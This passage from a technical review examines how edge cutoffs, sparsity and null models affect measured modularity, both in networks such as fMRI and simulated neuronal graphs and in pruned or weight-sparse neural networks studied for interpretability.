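McDiarmid and Skerman propose that a partition should be called significant only if its Q exceeds that of a typical random graph of the same density. Scoring higher than a random assignment of the same graph's nodes to modules is not enough. They point out in *Modularity and random graphs* (2025) that a random partition of any graph has an expected Q below zero, so almost any partition that an algorithm returns would pass this weaker test, including one from pure noise.

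The random graph should also match the real one in how unevenly its edges are spread across nodes. For graphs with any such distribution, Reichardt and Bornholdt's *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* replaces the estimate with 0.97 × ⟨√k⟩ / ⟨k⟩, where k is a node's number of edges and the brackets denote averages. If every node has ten edges, this gives 0.31. If half the nodes have two edges and half have eighteen, the average is still ten but the estimate drops to 0.27, so ignoring the unevenness would make the estimate slightly too high in this case. The formula is less accurate for sparse graphs, which tend to score higher than it predicts. For a trained neural network, a researcher can instead shuffle the model's weights and repeat the whole procedure, including the cutoff.

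### Hubs and triangles from a cutoff

Pure noise is an extreme case. In most data, edges that share a node have related weights because some nodes interact strongly with everything. Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied what a cutoff does to such data when there is no other structure, in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*. They give each node a random number, and the weight of an edge is the sum of its two nodes' numbers and its own random term, scaled so that all weights follow the same bell curve. The parameter ρ is the correlation between the weights of edges that share a node. It ranges from 0, where the weights are independent, to 0.5, where the nodes' numbers determine them completely.

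Before the cutoff is applied, the total weight of a node's edges also follows a bell curve. Afterward, a few nodes have far more edges than the rest. With ρ at 0.25 and a cutoff two standard deviations above the mean, an average node keeps about 1% of its possible edges, while a node whose number is two standard deviations above average keeps about 12%. In a network of 1,000 nodes, that is about 10 edges for the first and 124 for the second. The cutoff turns a moderate difference between nodes into a large one, and the resulting distribution of edges per node can look like the power laws that researchers often report in real networks. By adjusting the cutoff and ρ, Cantwell and colleagues roughly reproduced this distribution for a school friendship network, a co-authorship network and a protein network.

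The graphs also have short paths and orders of magnitude more triangles than random graphs of the same density. But they don't have communities, and their clustering coefficient falls towards zero as the number of nodes grows. This happens even where the number of triangles per node rises, because the number of pairs of neighbours rises faster. A cutoff on this kind of data can therefore explain hubs and triangles, but it can't explain modules in a large network beyond those that any random graph appears to have.

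Cantwell and colleagues warn that their model does not directly apply to correlations, which constrain one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. The general lower limit for A and C is

r_AC ≥ r_AB × r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, B and C do too, and A and C are related only through B, then the correlation between A and C is the product, 0.81. Any cutoff below 0.81 produces a triangle of three edges from two direct relationships. A random graph of equal density has few such triangles, so it is too weak a baseline for a graph made from correlations. In *Introduction to correlation networks*, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) describe thresholding as probably the most widespread way to turn correlations into networks, but write that it "suffers from multiple problems".

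Correlations that fade with distance can produce convincing modules, although triangles alone are not modules. Suppose 100 signals are arranged in a ring. Each has a correlation of 0.9 with its two neighbours, 0.81 with the next two, and so on, falling by a factor of 0.9 at each step. All positions in the ring are equivalent, so there is no natural place for a boundary. Applying a cutoff and binarising connects each node to a fixed number of nodes on either side. The following table gives the best Q for such rings, calculated with a formula from Guimerà and colleagues. The last column is Reichardt and Bornholdt's estimate for a random graph of the same density.

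| Cutoff | Edges per node | Modules in best partition | Q | Q of a random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

At every cutoff, the ring passes the test against a random graph by a wide margin, but that test shows only that the edges are not random. The modules are arcs of the ring. Their number depends on the cutoff, and shifting all their boundaries by one node would give an equally good partition. Brain regions that lie close together often have correlated signals, so an fMRI graph could contain some modules of this kind.

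### A stable score with unstable modules

McDiarmid and Skerman show that deleting a share ε of the edges in an unweighted graph changes the best Q by less than 2ε. Deleting 5% of the edges, for example, changes it by less than 0.10. This limit is not useful for the cutoffs in most of the studies so far, which remove well over half of the edges, because 2ε is then above 1.

The partition has no such guarantee and can change when a single edge is removed. For example, suppose a graph of 5,000 edges contains two groups of ten nodes, each fully connected inside, with one edge between the groups and none to the rest of the graph. Together the groups have 91 edges. The partition with the highest Q always puts them in one module, but always separates them if the joining edge is removed. They are merged because of the resolution limit, a known weakness of Q. In a graph with m edges, the partition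 with the highest Q never splits a connected component that has fewer than √(2m) edges, which here is 100.

The limit depends on the total number of edges, so a cutoff can also change these modules without removing any of their edges. If it removes 1,000 edges elsewhere in the graph, √(2m) falls to 89. The pair still has its 91 edges but now splits into two modules.

The weight of an edge may have nothing to do with the modules, in which case a cutoff resembles random deletion. McDiarmid and Skerman showed that if the deleted edges are a random sample and many edges per node remain, the Q of the reduced graph is close to that of the full one. They also showed that if many edges remain in total but few per node, Q is unlikely to be much too low but can be much too high. A sparse graph can therefore overstate the modularity of the original network even when the deletion was unbiased.

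### When the true modules do not win

Researchers test whether a method finds real modules by planting them in a network. They assign nodes to groups and make edges more likely within a group than between groups. Reichardt and Bornholdt used 128 nodes in four groups of 32, with an average of 16 edges per node. If the groups made no difference, about four of the 16 edges would stay inside a node's own group. With six inside, the groups are real, but the planted partition has a modularity (Q) of only 6/16 − 1/4, or 0.125. A random graph of this density has a Q of about 0.23 to 0.26, so some accidental partition will score higher than the true one, and a search for the highest Q will pick the wrong partition. The planted partition reaches the random graph's range only when about eight of the 16 edges stay inside.

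Planted groups are easier to detect in denser graphs. In a large network with 100 edges per node, they can be detected when only about 35% of the edges fall inside them. A cutoff that thins a graph without removing more edges between modules than inside them therefore hides modules that were detectable in the full graph. Weighted graphs have a similar limit on what any method can detect.

Even in a dense graph, the true partition can have a lower modularity (Q) than another partition. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a graph with three planted groups of equal size. The density is 66% inside the first group, 12% inside the second and 6% inside the third. It is 4% between the second group and each of the others, and zero between the first and third. The true partition has a Q of 0.30, but merging the two sparser groups raises Q to 0.34.

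A network can also have two correct divisions into modules. In an example from Reichardt and Bornholdt, four modules of 128 nodes each contain four smaller modules of 32. The four large modules have a Q of about 0.53 and the sixteen small ones about 0.46, while a random graph of the same density would have about 0.20. The resolution parameter γ determines which level is found, with the large modules at γ = 1 and the small ones at γ = 2.2. A method that reports either level is correct, but a measure of success based on the other level would count it as a failure.

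### Cutting until the network starts to break

Bordier and colleagues used planted modules to test percolation analysis, a rule for choosing the cutoff. It removes edges from weakest to strongest and, after each step, counts the nodes in the largest connected component, which is the largest set of nodes that are all linked by some path. At first, the stronger edges hold the component together. The rule sets the cutoff where the component starts to break apart, in the hope that most of the noise has gone by then and most of the real structure remains.

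Bordier and colleagues generated networks of 600 nodes with an average of 12 edges each and modules of 5 to 50 nodes. Each node had about 80% of its edges, and 80% of its edge weight, inside its own module. They then searched for modules at many cutoffs with three methods. One maximises modularity (Q), and another, Infomap, searches for the partition that gives the shortest description of a random walk on the graph. The third, Asymptotical Surprise, measures how far the density inside modules departs from that expected in a random graph. They scored the results with normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the detected partition matches the planted one and 0 if it carries no information about it.

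In networks without noise, pruning did not improve any of the three methods, and too strict a cutoff made all of them worse. The harm began roughly at the percolation point. These results are expected because the networks were built so that the share of edges outside a module equalled the share of weight outside it, which made edges between modules as heavy on average as edges inside them. A weight cutoff therefore could not distinguish the two kinds of edges and could only lose information.

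For a more realistic test, Bordier and colleagues turned each network into simulated brain recordings. They generated a series of 150 values for every node, so that the correlations between the series reproduced the network's edges, and added the type of noise found in fMRI. They did this for groups of 20, 40 or 60 simulated people at two noise levels, averaged the correlations within each group, and applied the cutoffs to the average. This time a moderate cutoff helped, because raising the cutoff first improved recovery by removing weak correlations and then reduced it by removing real edges too. Recovery peaked close to the percolation point for all three methods.

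This is good evidence that a cutoff can help, at least when most weak edges are false. The planted networks had 3,600 edges among 179,700 possible pairs, so 98% of the pairs had no true edge, but noise gave nearly all of them a small correlation. The benefit would probably be smaller in an interaction graph where weak edges are real. The reported tests also use only one level of mixing between modules, at which the modules are fairly easy to find.

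The rule can fail when the modules are very clear. In the eight-node graph from the first section, the weakest edges are the sixteen between the two halves. Removing them would split the graph, so the rule stops before removing them and keeps all 28 edges. Binarising then hides the halves, as it did at a cutoff of 0.1. Any rule that keeps the network in one piece must keep some edges between every module and the rest, even if those edges are noise.

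A single weakly attached node causes a different problem. If a ninth node joined the graph by one edge of weight 0.1, the largest component would start to shrink as soon as that edge was removed, regardless of how the other eight nodes were connected. In practice the component shrinks in steps, and someone has to decide which step counts as the start of the break-up. A module whose edges are all weak can also fall apart before the cutoff is high enough to remove the noise elsewhere.

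### Which properties survive edge removal

In the networks of Bordier and colleagues, heavy edges had no built-in tendency to attach to nodes with many edges. Yan and colleagues, who found that this tendency kept groups stable in real networks, also tested it with planted modules. They built a network of 1,000 nodes and eight modules in which every edge had the same weight, so applying a cutoff amounted to deleting edges at random. The detected groups began to change after only a small share of the edges had been deleted, although the network stayed well connected until half were gone.

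Yan and colleagues then gave each edge a weight proportional to the product of its two nodes' numbers of edges, plus an error of up to 100% in either direction. With these weights, the groups survived the loss of most edges, even though many nodes lost all their connections early on. This is probably because a cutoff in such a network mainly removes edges of poorly connected nodes and leaves the centre of each module dense, while random deletion thins every part equally. However, the researchers compared the groups after each cut with those the same algorithm had found in the uncut network, not with the eight planted modules, so groups that were wrong at the start would still score well if they stayed the same.

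Other properties were less robust, to degrees that varied between networks. Average path length became undefined once a network split. In the airline network, where small airports have only light connections, global efficiency also fell early. In the world trade network, where the correlation between edge weight and number of edges was 0.95, nearly every property except path length and clustering changed little under heavy pruning. The correlation was only 0.26 in the structural brain networks, but no measure changed much until a substantial share of the edges had been removed. So even if a study's modules are stable across cutoffs, its other network measures may not be.

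Yan and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require community detection. It uses the graph's Laplacian, a matrix whose eigenvectors describe the large-scale divisions of the graph. The check is 1 minus the ratio of the largest eigenvalue for the removed edges to the largest for the whole graph. A value close to 1 limits how far the relevant eigenvectors can have turned. For the eight-node graph, the value is 0.56 at a cutoff of 0.3, where the best partition is the same as in the uncut graph, and 0.22 at a cutoff of 0.7, where the best partition is different. A high value therefore suggests that the modules have survived, but a middling one, like 0.56, does not mean that they have changed.

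### Simulated neurons with known wiring

In all these tests the researcher cuts a graph whose edges are known. In brain research, and often in interpretability, researchers must infer the edges from activity. Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*. They placed 512 artificial neurons in a grid of 64 small squares, eight to a square, with narrow channels between neighbouring squares. Each neuron grew an axon, the fibre that carries its signals, and could connect to neurons along the axon's path. When axons averaged 0.3 mm in length, more than half of all connections stayed within a square, and the wiring had a Q of nearly 0.8. When they averaged 3 mm, only 16% of connections stayed within a square, and Q was about 0.5. Randomised networks with the same number of connections per neuron had about half the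 Q in each case.

Barjuan and colleagues then simulated 200 seconds of activity for many combinations of two settings, the strength of the excitatory connections and the level of background noise. For every ordered pair of neurons, they calculated how much the first neuron's past activity helped to predict the second's activity. They converted these values to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the mean, and kept the pairs with z-scores above 1, 2 or 3. The table shows the best result for each measure over all activity settings, and the two measures can reach their best values at different settings.

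| Average axon length | True connections found (z = 1, 2, 3) | Inferred connections that are real (z = 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 90%, 84%, 74% | 16%, 30%, 43% |
| 0.7 mm | 87%, 76%, 62% | 19%, 34%, 47% |
| 1.5 mm | 77%, 60%, 43% | 23%, 39%, 53% |
| 3.0 mm | 66%, 44%, 26% | 22%, 36%, 48% |

A strict cutoff loses real connections but removes even more false ones. At z = 3, at most about half of the inferred connections are real. This is still far better than guessing, since only 1 to 4% of all possible connections exist.

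The cutoff had a more regular effect on modularity. Barjuan and colleagues describe it as acting mainly as a "global scaling factor". Changing it raised or lowered measures such as density and global efficiency, but the pattern across activity settings stayed much the same. At every cutoff, for example, the inferred network became more modular as excitation rose and noise fell. In these simulations, then, changing the cutoff would usually not have changed which of two kinds of activity gave the more modular graph.

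The pattern did not hold in two situations. Under strict cutoffs, clustering behaved differently because too few edges remained for many triangles to form. At low noise, the inferred network often split into separate pieces, which left its diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between nodes) undefined. This happened most in highly modular networks and under strict cutoffs, where a search for modules would be most likely to count the pieces as modules.

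Even where the cutoff only rescales Q, it affects whether the inferred network appears more or less modular than the real wiring. For the shortest axons, the graph at z = 3 was still denser than the true network, and matching the true Q would have required an extremely strict cutoff. For axons of intermediate length, the same wiring could give an inferred Q above the true value when excitation was strong and noise was low, and below it when excitation was weak and noise was high. No single cutoff could correct both errors, because they came from the activity. Matching the true Q would also not show that the inferred modules were correct, since two networks can have the same Q and entirely different groups.

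## Image classifiers with pruned weights

All the cutoffs so far removed edges from a graph without changing the underlying network. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020) instead looked for modules in neural networks with pruned weights. These were small image classifiers that assign each picture to one of ten classes. The team pruned them because pressure to minimise connections may be one cause of modularity in living things. But pruning also makes a network sparse, and the best partition of a sparse graph looks modular even when its edges are random. The study therefore had to distinguish any modules produced by training from apparent modules caused by sparsity alone.

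### The normalised cut

The graph has one node for every input pixel, neuron and output. Edges run between adjacent layers, and an edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's own weight. The team scored partitions by the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Q:

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

The sum runs over the k modules. W(X_i, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave module X_i, and vol(X_i) is the total strength of its nodes. Each term is therefore the share of a module's edge weight that goes outside it, and a low n-cut means a modular network. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share. In the eight-node graph, the n-cut is 0.59 for the two halves, an average share of 30%, and 2.67 for the four pairs, an average share of 67%. Like Q, the n-cut depends on the cutoff. Removing every edge below 0.7 lowers the n-cut of the pairs from 2.67 to 0.

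Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged, so weight growth during training does not by itself improve a network's score. The n-cut tends to rise with the number of modules, k, so values for different k are not comparable.

The team used spectral clustering to look for the partition with the lowest n-cut. This method solves an easier version of that problem. It computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the matrix of edge weights and D has the node strengths on its diagonal. Each eigenvector contains one number per node, so every node gets k coordinates. If the graph consisted of k separate pieces, all the nodes in a piece would have the same coordinates. If weak edges join the pieces, the nodes of each piece still lie close together, and the k-means algorithm can sort them into k groups.

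The researcher chooses the number of modules, k, in advance, so pruning can't change it, whereas with Louvain it could. Pruning can still change the modules' membership and their n-cut.

### Comparing networks with their own shuffles

The classifiers were multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and every neuron started out connected to every neuron in the next layer. The team trained ten networks on each of three collections of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10, converted to greyscale). After a first phase of training, the team kept training the networks while gradually setting more weights to zero, until 90% of the weights were zero (90% sparsity). They then divided each network into four modules.

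As a null model, they made 320 shuffled copies of each network and clustered each copy. They shuffled the weights randomly within each layer, zeros included, so every layer kept the same weight values and the same number of zeros.

A 2021 follow-up study named the two ways to read the results. Absolute clusterability is higher when the n-cut is lower, while relative clusterability is higher when the n-cut is further below the n-cuts of the shuffled networks. Only relative clusterability can show that the arrangement of the weights matters, and not just their number and size.

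The table gives average n-cuts from the 2020 study, all calculated with four modules. The last column gives the number of networks whose n-cut was lower than that of every one of their 320 shuffled versions.

| Training data | Before pruning | After pruning | Shuffles after pruning | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.44 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.18 | 1.880 | 1.992 | 10 of 10 |
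| CIFAR-10 | 2.43 | 2.06 | 2.001 | 1 of 10 |
| Random images, labels not learned | 2.338 | 2.093 | 2.081 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, labels memorised | 2.464 | 1.880 | 2.008 | 10 of 10 |

The MNIST networks scored 2% below their shuffles on average, and the Fashion-MNIST networks 6% below. The CIFAR-10 networks scored above theirs, and five of the ten were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. The CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of 42%, compared with 98% on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST. Even in the Fashion-MNIST networks, 47% of an average module's edge weight left the module. The team described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

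The results also depended on k, the number of modules. They were broadly the same with seven or ten modules as with four. With two modules, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks scored below all their shuffles, but none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks did. The team conjectured that their results hold for any k that is not too small.

### Pruning networks that had learned nothing

The most informative result comes from networks that failed to learn. The team trained them on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks could not memorise so many in the available training time, so their accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cut was 2.338, within the range of 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks. Pruning lowered it to 2.093.

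The shuffled copies averaged 2.081, so sparsity alone was enough to produce the drop between those two numbers. The drop by itself is therefore not evidence that pruning made the networks more modular. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 gave almost the same result.

Sparsity also explains most of the drop in n-cut in networks that did learn. On MNIST, pruning lowered the average n-cut by 0.44, and shuffles of the pruned networks scored 0.43 lower than shuffles of the unpruned ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the n-cut fell by 0.30 for the networks and by 0.33 for their shuffles. The Fashion-MNIST networks were already more modular than their shuffles before pruning, and pruning slightly narrowed the gap.

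To test whether learning contributes to modularity, the team reduced the random data to 3,000 images and trained for longer. The networks now memorised every label. After pruning, their n-cut was 1.880, against 2.008 for their shuffles, and all ten networks scored below every shuffle. The team also trained networks on the same data with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. These networks failed to memorise the labels, and their n-cut was 2.038, close to the 2.055 of their shuffles. Dropout itself is unlikely to explain why the difference was so small, because it made networks trained on real images more modular. On MNIST, it lowered the n-cut after pruning from 2.000 to 1.840 and left that of the shuffles almost unchanged.

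Relative clusterability therefore seems to come with learning, even when the network only memorises its training data. This makes relative clusterability harder to interpret. Random pixels with random labels contain no meaningful subtasks, so a network's weights can form modules even if no module does anything a person could describe.

### The positions of the zeros

An ordinary shuffle changes both which weights are zero and how the remaining weights are arranged. The team therefore used a second null model, which leaves the zeros in place and shuffles only the remaining weights.

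MNIST networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 1.84, compared with 1.90 for shuffles that kept the zeros in place and 2.04 for ordinary shuffles. The positions of the zeros account for about two-thirds of the networks' advantage over ordinary shuffles. Without dropout, the shuffles that kept the zeros in place averaged 2.07, slightly worse than the ordinary ones, so the networks' advantage came entirely from the arrangement of the surviving weights.

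The representative networks presented in the study are all more modular than the positions of their zeros would predict, but the full results are less consistent. All ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout scored below every ordinary shuffle, but none scored below all the shuffles that kept the zeros in place.

The appropriate null model depends on the claim. For claims about the pruned network itself, the ordinary shuffle is a fair baseline, because the pattern of zeros is a real property of that network. Neither shuffle can show whether the modules existed before pruning, which requires looking at unpruned networks.

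### Networks without pruning

Filan, Casper and colleagues did so in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), using 12 modules and 50 shuffles, so their n-cuts are on a different scale from those of 2020. They also tested convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In the graphs of these networks, each node is a channel, the output of one set of filters, and each edge weight is the total size of the filter weights between two channels. The table gives average n-cuts, with the average for the shuffles after the slash. The brackets show how many of five networks scored below all 50 shuffles.

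| Network and data | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 10.02 / 10.17 (5) | 8.88 / 9.18 (5) |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 9.88 / 10.08 (5) | 8.69 / 9.03 (5) |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.69 / 10.67 (0) | 10.46 / 10.03 (0) |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 10.64 / 10.67 (1) | 10.38 / 10.06 (0) |
| Larger convolutional with dropout, CIFAR-10 | 8.84 / 8.28 (0) | 6.34 / 7.98 (5) |

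The perceptrons had some modular structure without any pruning, but their n-cuts were only 1 to 2% below those of their shuffled versions. Pruning widened the gap to 3 or 4%, so with 12 modules it added modular structure beyond what sparsity alone explains.

Pruning did not make the small convolutional networks more modular relative to their shuffles. On MNIST it lowered their n-cut, where lower means more modular, from 10.69 to 10.46, but the n-cut of the shuffles fell much further. Filan and colleagues trained these networks in four ways on both datasets, and none of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Pruning even removed existing modularity from the networks trained on MNIST with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Before pruning, their n-cut was 8.05, far below the 10.25 of their shuffles. After pruning, it was 10.75, and that of their shuffles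 was 9.76.

The larger convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, showed the opposite pattern. It was less clusterable than its shuffles before pruning and much more clusterable than them afterwards. The effect of pruning on relative clusterability therefore varies between types of network, and results from one type don't reliably predict results from another.

Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that others had trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They did not prune these networks, so no cutoff affected the result. Each network scored below at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but some of the differences were small. ResNet-34 scored 6.318 against 6.375, a difference of less than 1% that was significant only because the shuffles varied so little. The largest difference was 7%, for ResNet-18. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural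 Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) describe image classifiers up to this scale as "often highly clusterable", but "highly" fits the statistical significance of these differences better than their size.

### When small groups break off

Some perceptrons trained with L2 regularisation had an n-cut close to zero because small groups of neurons had become practically disconnected from the rest of the network. An n-cut this low would normally mean almost perfect modules, but almost no edge weight leaves a disconnected group, so it adds almost nothing to the n-cut, however few neurons it contains. For example, if the eight-node graph had two extra nodes connected only to each other, separating that pair from the original eight would give an n-cut of 0, even though the connections among the eight were unchanged.

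Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt that the low values did not reflect "the true clusterability of the bulk of the network". They were right about the low values, but retraining in this way selects networks by their n-cut. Removing the disconnected groups and scoring the rest of each network would have avoided this selection.

Shuffled networks may have the same problem. L1 regularisation, another penalty on large weights, tends to leave many weights close to zero. Pruned MNIST perceptrons trained with L1 regularisation scored 10.06, while their shuffles scored only 2.72. Randomly scattering a few large weights could easily leave small groups isolated, which would explain the shuffles' low score. If so, these networks' poor relative clusterability is weak evidence about their own structure.

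### Whether the modules have distinct functions

The 2020 study included an early test of function on one pruned Fashion-MNIST network, divided into ten modules. The team split the modules by layer into 24 pieces and ablated each piece by setting its incoming weights to zero. They counted a piece as important if it contained at least 5% of its layer's neurons and ablating it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than ablating any of 100 random groups of the same size. Nine pieces met these criteria. Ablating the most important one reduced accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 for random groups.

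A piece of a network can be important without having a function of its own. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested pieces for coherence as well as importance, in networks from small perceptrons to ImageNet models. They compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

More pieces ranked as highly important than chance would predict, but the typical piece was not always more important than a random group. In the larger CIFAR-10 network, pieces based on the weights scored 0.68 on a measure where 1 means no difference from random groups.

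In one test of coherence, Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite all the neurons in a piece as strongly as possible. If a single image can excite them all, they probably respond to related features. Pieces generally did better than random groups on this test, but they showed almost no specialisation by class. If a piece served to recognise shoes, ablating it should harm that class more than others. Yet ablating a piece often spread the damage more evenly over the classes than ablating a random group did. The pieces therefore seem to specialise in features of the image, such as shapes or textures, and not in the classes the network has to name.

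A less interesting explanation is that clustering groups near-duplicate neurons together. These would respond to the same images, and removing all the copies at once would do more damage than removing a few. Hod and colleagues argue that duplicates do not fully explain the results. Networks trained without regularisation should contain fewer duplicates, yet on many measures they showed more importance and coherence. Hod and colleagues offer the tests mainly as a way to find groups worth studying, since the tests do not identify what any group does.

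The clearest match between modules and functions comes from an artificial task. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on images of two digits side by side to give the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately before combining the results. After pruning, these networks scored 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. When both halves always showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. Hod and colleagues examined modules in the first layer of networks trained on the sums and found that almost all of them responded mainly to one half of the image. However, the task was designed with this division, and another attempt to build in a division failed. Mixing digits with images of lines for the network to count did not make the networks more modular than training on the lines alone.

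### Sparse models since 2021

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied the n-cut and both kinds of shuffle to a vision transformer, an image model built from attention heads like those of GPT-2. Zhang pruned it to 70% and 90% sparsity and trained it further to recover accuracy. The shuffles' average n-cut was higher than the network's by 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Giving an unpruned copy the same extra training did not change the gap. At 70% sparsity, however, the gap was only 0.33 when the shuffles kept the zeros in place, so most of the added modularity came from which weights were pruned.

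Zhang then looked for class circuits, the sets of parts that decide whether an image belongs to a given class. If pruning had simplified the model's decisions, these circuits should have become smaller or shared fewer nodes. In the original model, a circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and in the main pruned models it was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. Circuits for different classes also shared no fewer nodes. The circuits contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The more modular weights were therefore not evidence that the model made simpler decisions.

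Another approach is to keep a model sparse for most of its training, so that it has to learn with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

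They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, with every other node frozen at its average activation. Freezing the circuit's own nodes instead severely harmed performance. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it had only 12 nodes and nine edges. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

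Gao and colleagues searched for the parts that a task needs, without considering how strongly those parts connect to the rest, so these circuits are not modules in the sense of community detection. Some of the 16-fold difference may also come directly from sparsity. In a model with few edges, even a circuit with many nodes has few edges, as in Zhang's pruned models.

Better evidence comes from using a circuit to predict the full model's errors. In one model, the circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model made these errors, and so did dense models of similar ability.

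Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on sentences from simple stories and usually found smaller circuits in sparse models too. In a control much like the one with random images, Drori searched for a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule that makes no sense in English. About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for something that the model never learned to do. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits that Drori says may be less faithful.

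In later work, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains one transformer design at five levels of sparsity, from dense to 90% sparse, to measure how sparsity affects claims about circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

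Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, so they do not expect to train a frontier model this way. They have also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model's prediction of the mark changed too, but they call these results preliminary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead starts from an existing dense model and rewrites its weights as products of sparse matrices. According to Zhang, this also gives smaller circuits when the circuits being compared reproduce their models equally well.

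## Cutoffs set by how much performance the model keeps

A researcher can set the cutoff by removing edges from the smallest up, running the model without them, and stopping when its accuracy or loss (a measure of how badly it predicts) crosses a chosen tolerance. Unlike a cutoff on weight or density, this method takes into account what the edges do in the model. If the model still works after losing 90% of its edges, those edges seem safe to ignore. But the researcher still has to choose the tolerance, and that choice can also affect which modules are found.

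### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, combined this rule with a search for modules. It described each layer by a new set of features, each a weighted mixture of neurons, and used these as nodes instead of neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

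They found these features in two steps, working back from the output. First, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. They dropped the directions along which activity hardly varied and rescaled the rest. Then they measured how strongly each direction affects the next layer, rotated the directions so that each should interact with as few features there as possible, and dropped those with no effect.

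The edge weights come from integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much one quantity contributes to another. For one input x, the influence of feature j on feature i in the next layer is

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) × ∫₀¹ (∂F_i / ∂f_j)(α f(x)) dα

Here f(x) is the layer's activity and F_i is the function that turns it into feature i. The integral averages the sensitivity of i to j as the activity rises from zero to its real level. The edge weight E_ij is the root mean square of A_ij over many inputs, so positive and negative influences don't cancel.

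To ablate the edge from j to i, the team set j to zero only when calculating i. They used the real value of j for every other feature in the next layer, then ran the rest of the model as usual. Testing every possible number of removed edges would take too long, so they used a bisection search. They removed a share of the edges, then tried a larger share if the model stayed within the tolerance or a smaller one if it didn't, halving the remaining range each time. This usually took 10 to 20 tests.

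The search works properly only if performance gets steadily worse as edges are removed. It also relies on edge weight as a guide to importance. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the procedure could otherwise remove an important edge while keeping less important ones.

### How the tolerance changes every weight

The team then ran the Leiden algorithm on the graph, weighting each edge by log(E/ε) instead of E, where ε is the weight of the smallest edge needed to keep accuracy high. They were looking for modules that could be disconnected by removing only a few nodes. Counting those nodes directly takes too much computation, so the logarithm was meant to approximate the count.

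In this formula, ε also affects the relative weights of the edges that are kept. With base-10 logarithms, edges of 10ε and 1,000ε get weights of 1 and 3. If a stricter tolerance lowers ε by a factor of ten, the same edges get weights of 2 and 4. The heavier edge then counts twice as much as the lighter one instead of three times as much, although neither was near the original cutoff. Moving an ordinary cutoff does not change the relative weights of the surviving edges.

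The eight-node graph from the first section shows how this can change the modules. Suppose its nodes belong to a larger model and the weakest edge the model needs lies elsewhere, so ε can be lower than the weight of any edge among the eight nodes. The table gives the new weights and the modularity score, Q, for these nodes alone at γ = 1.

| ε | Edges within pairs | Edges between pairs in a half | Edges between halves | Q of the halves | Best partition |
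|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | Two halves |
| 0.02 | 1.65 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.03 | Two halves |
| 0.002 | 2.65 | 2.40 | 2.00 | −0.02 | One module |

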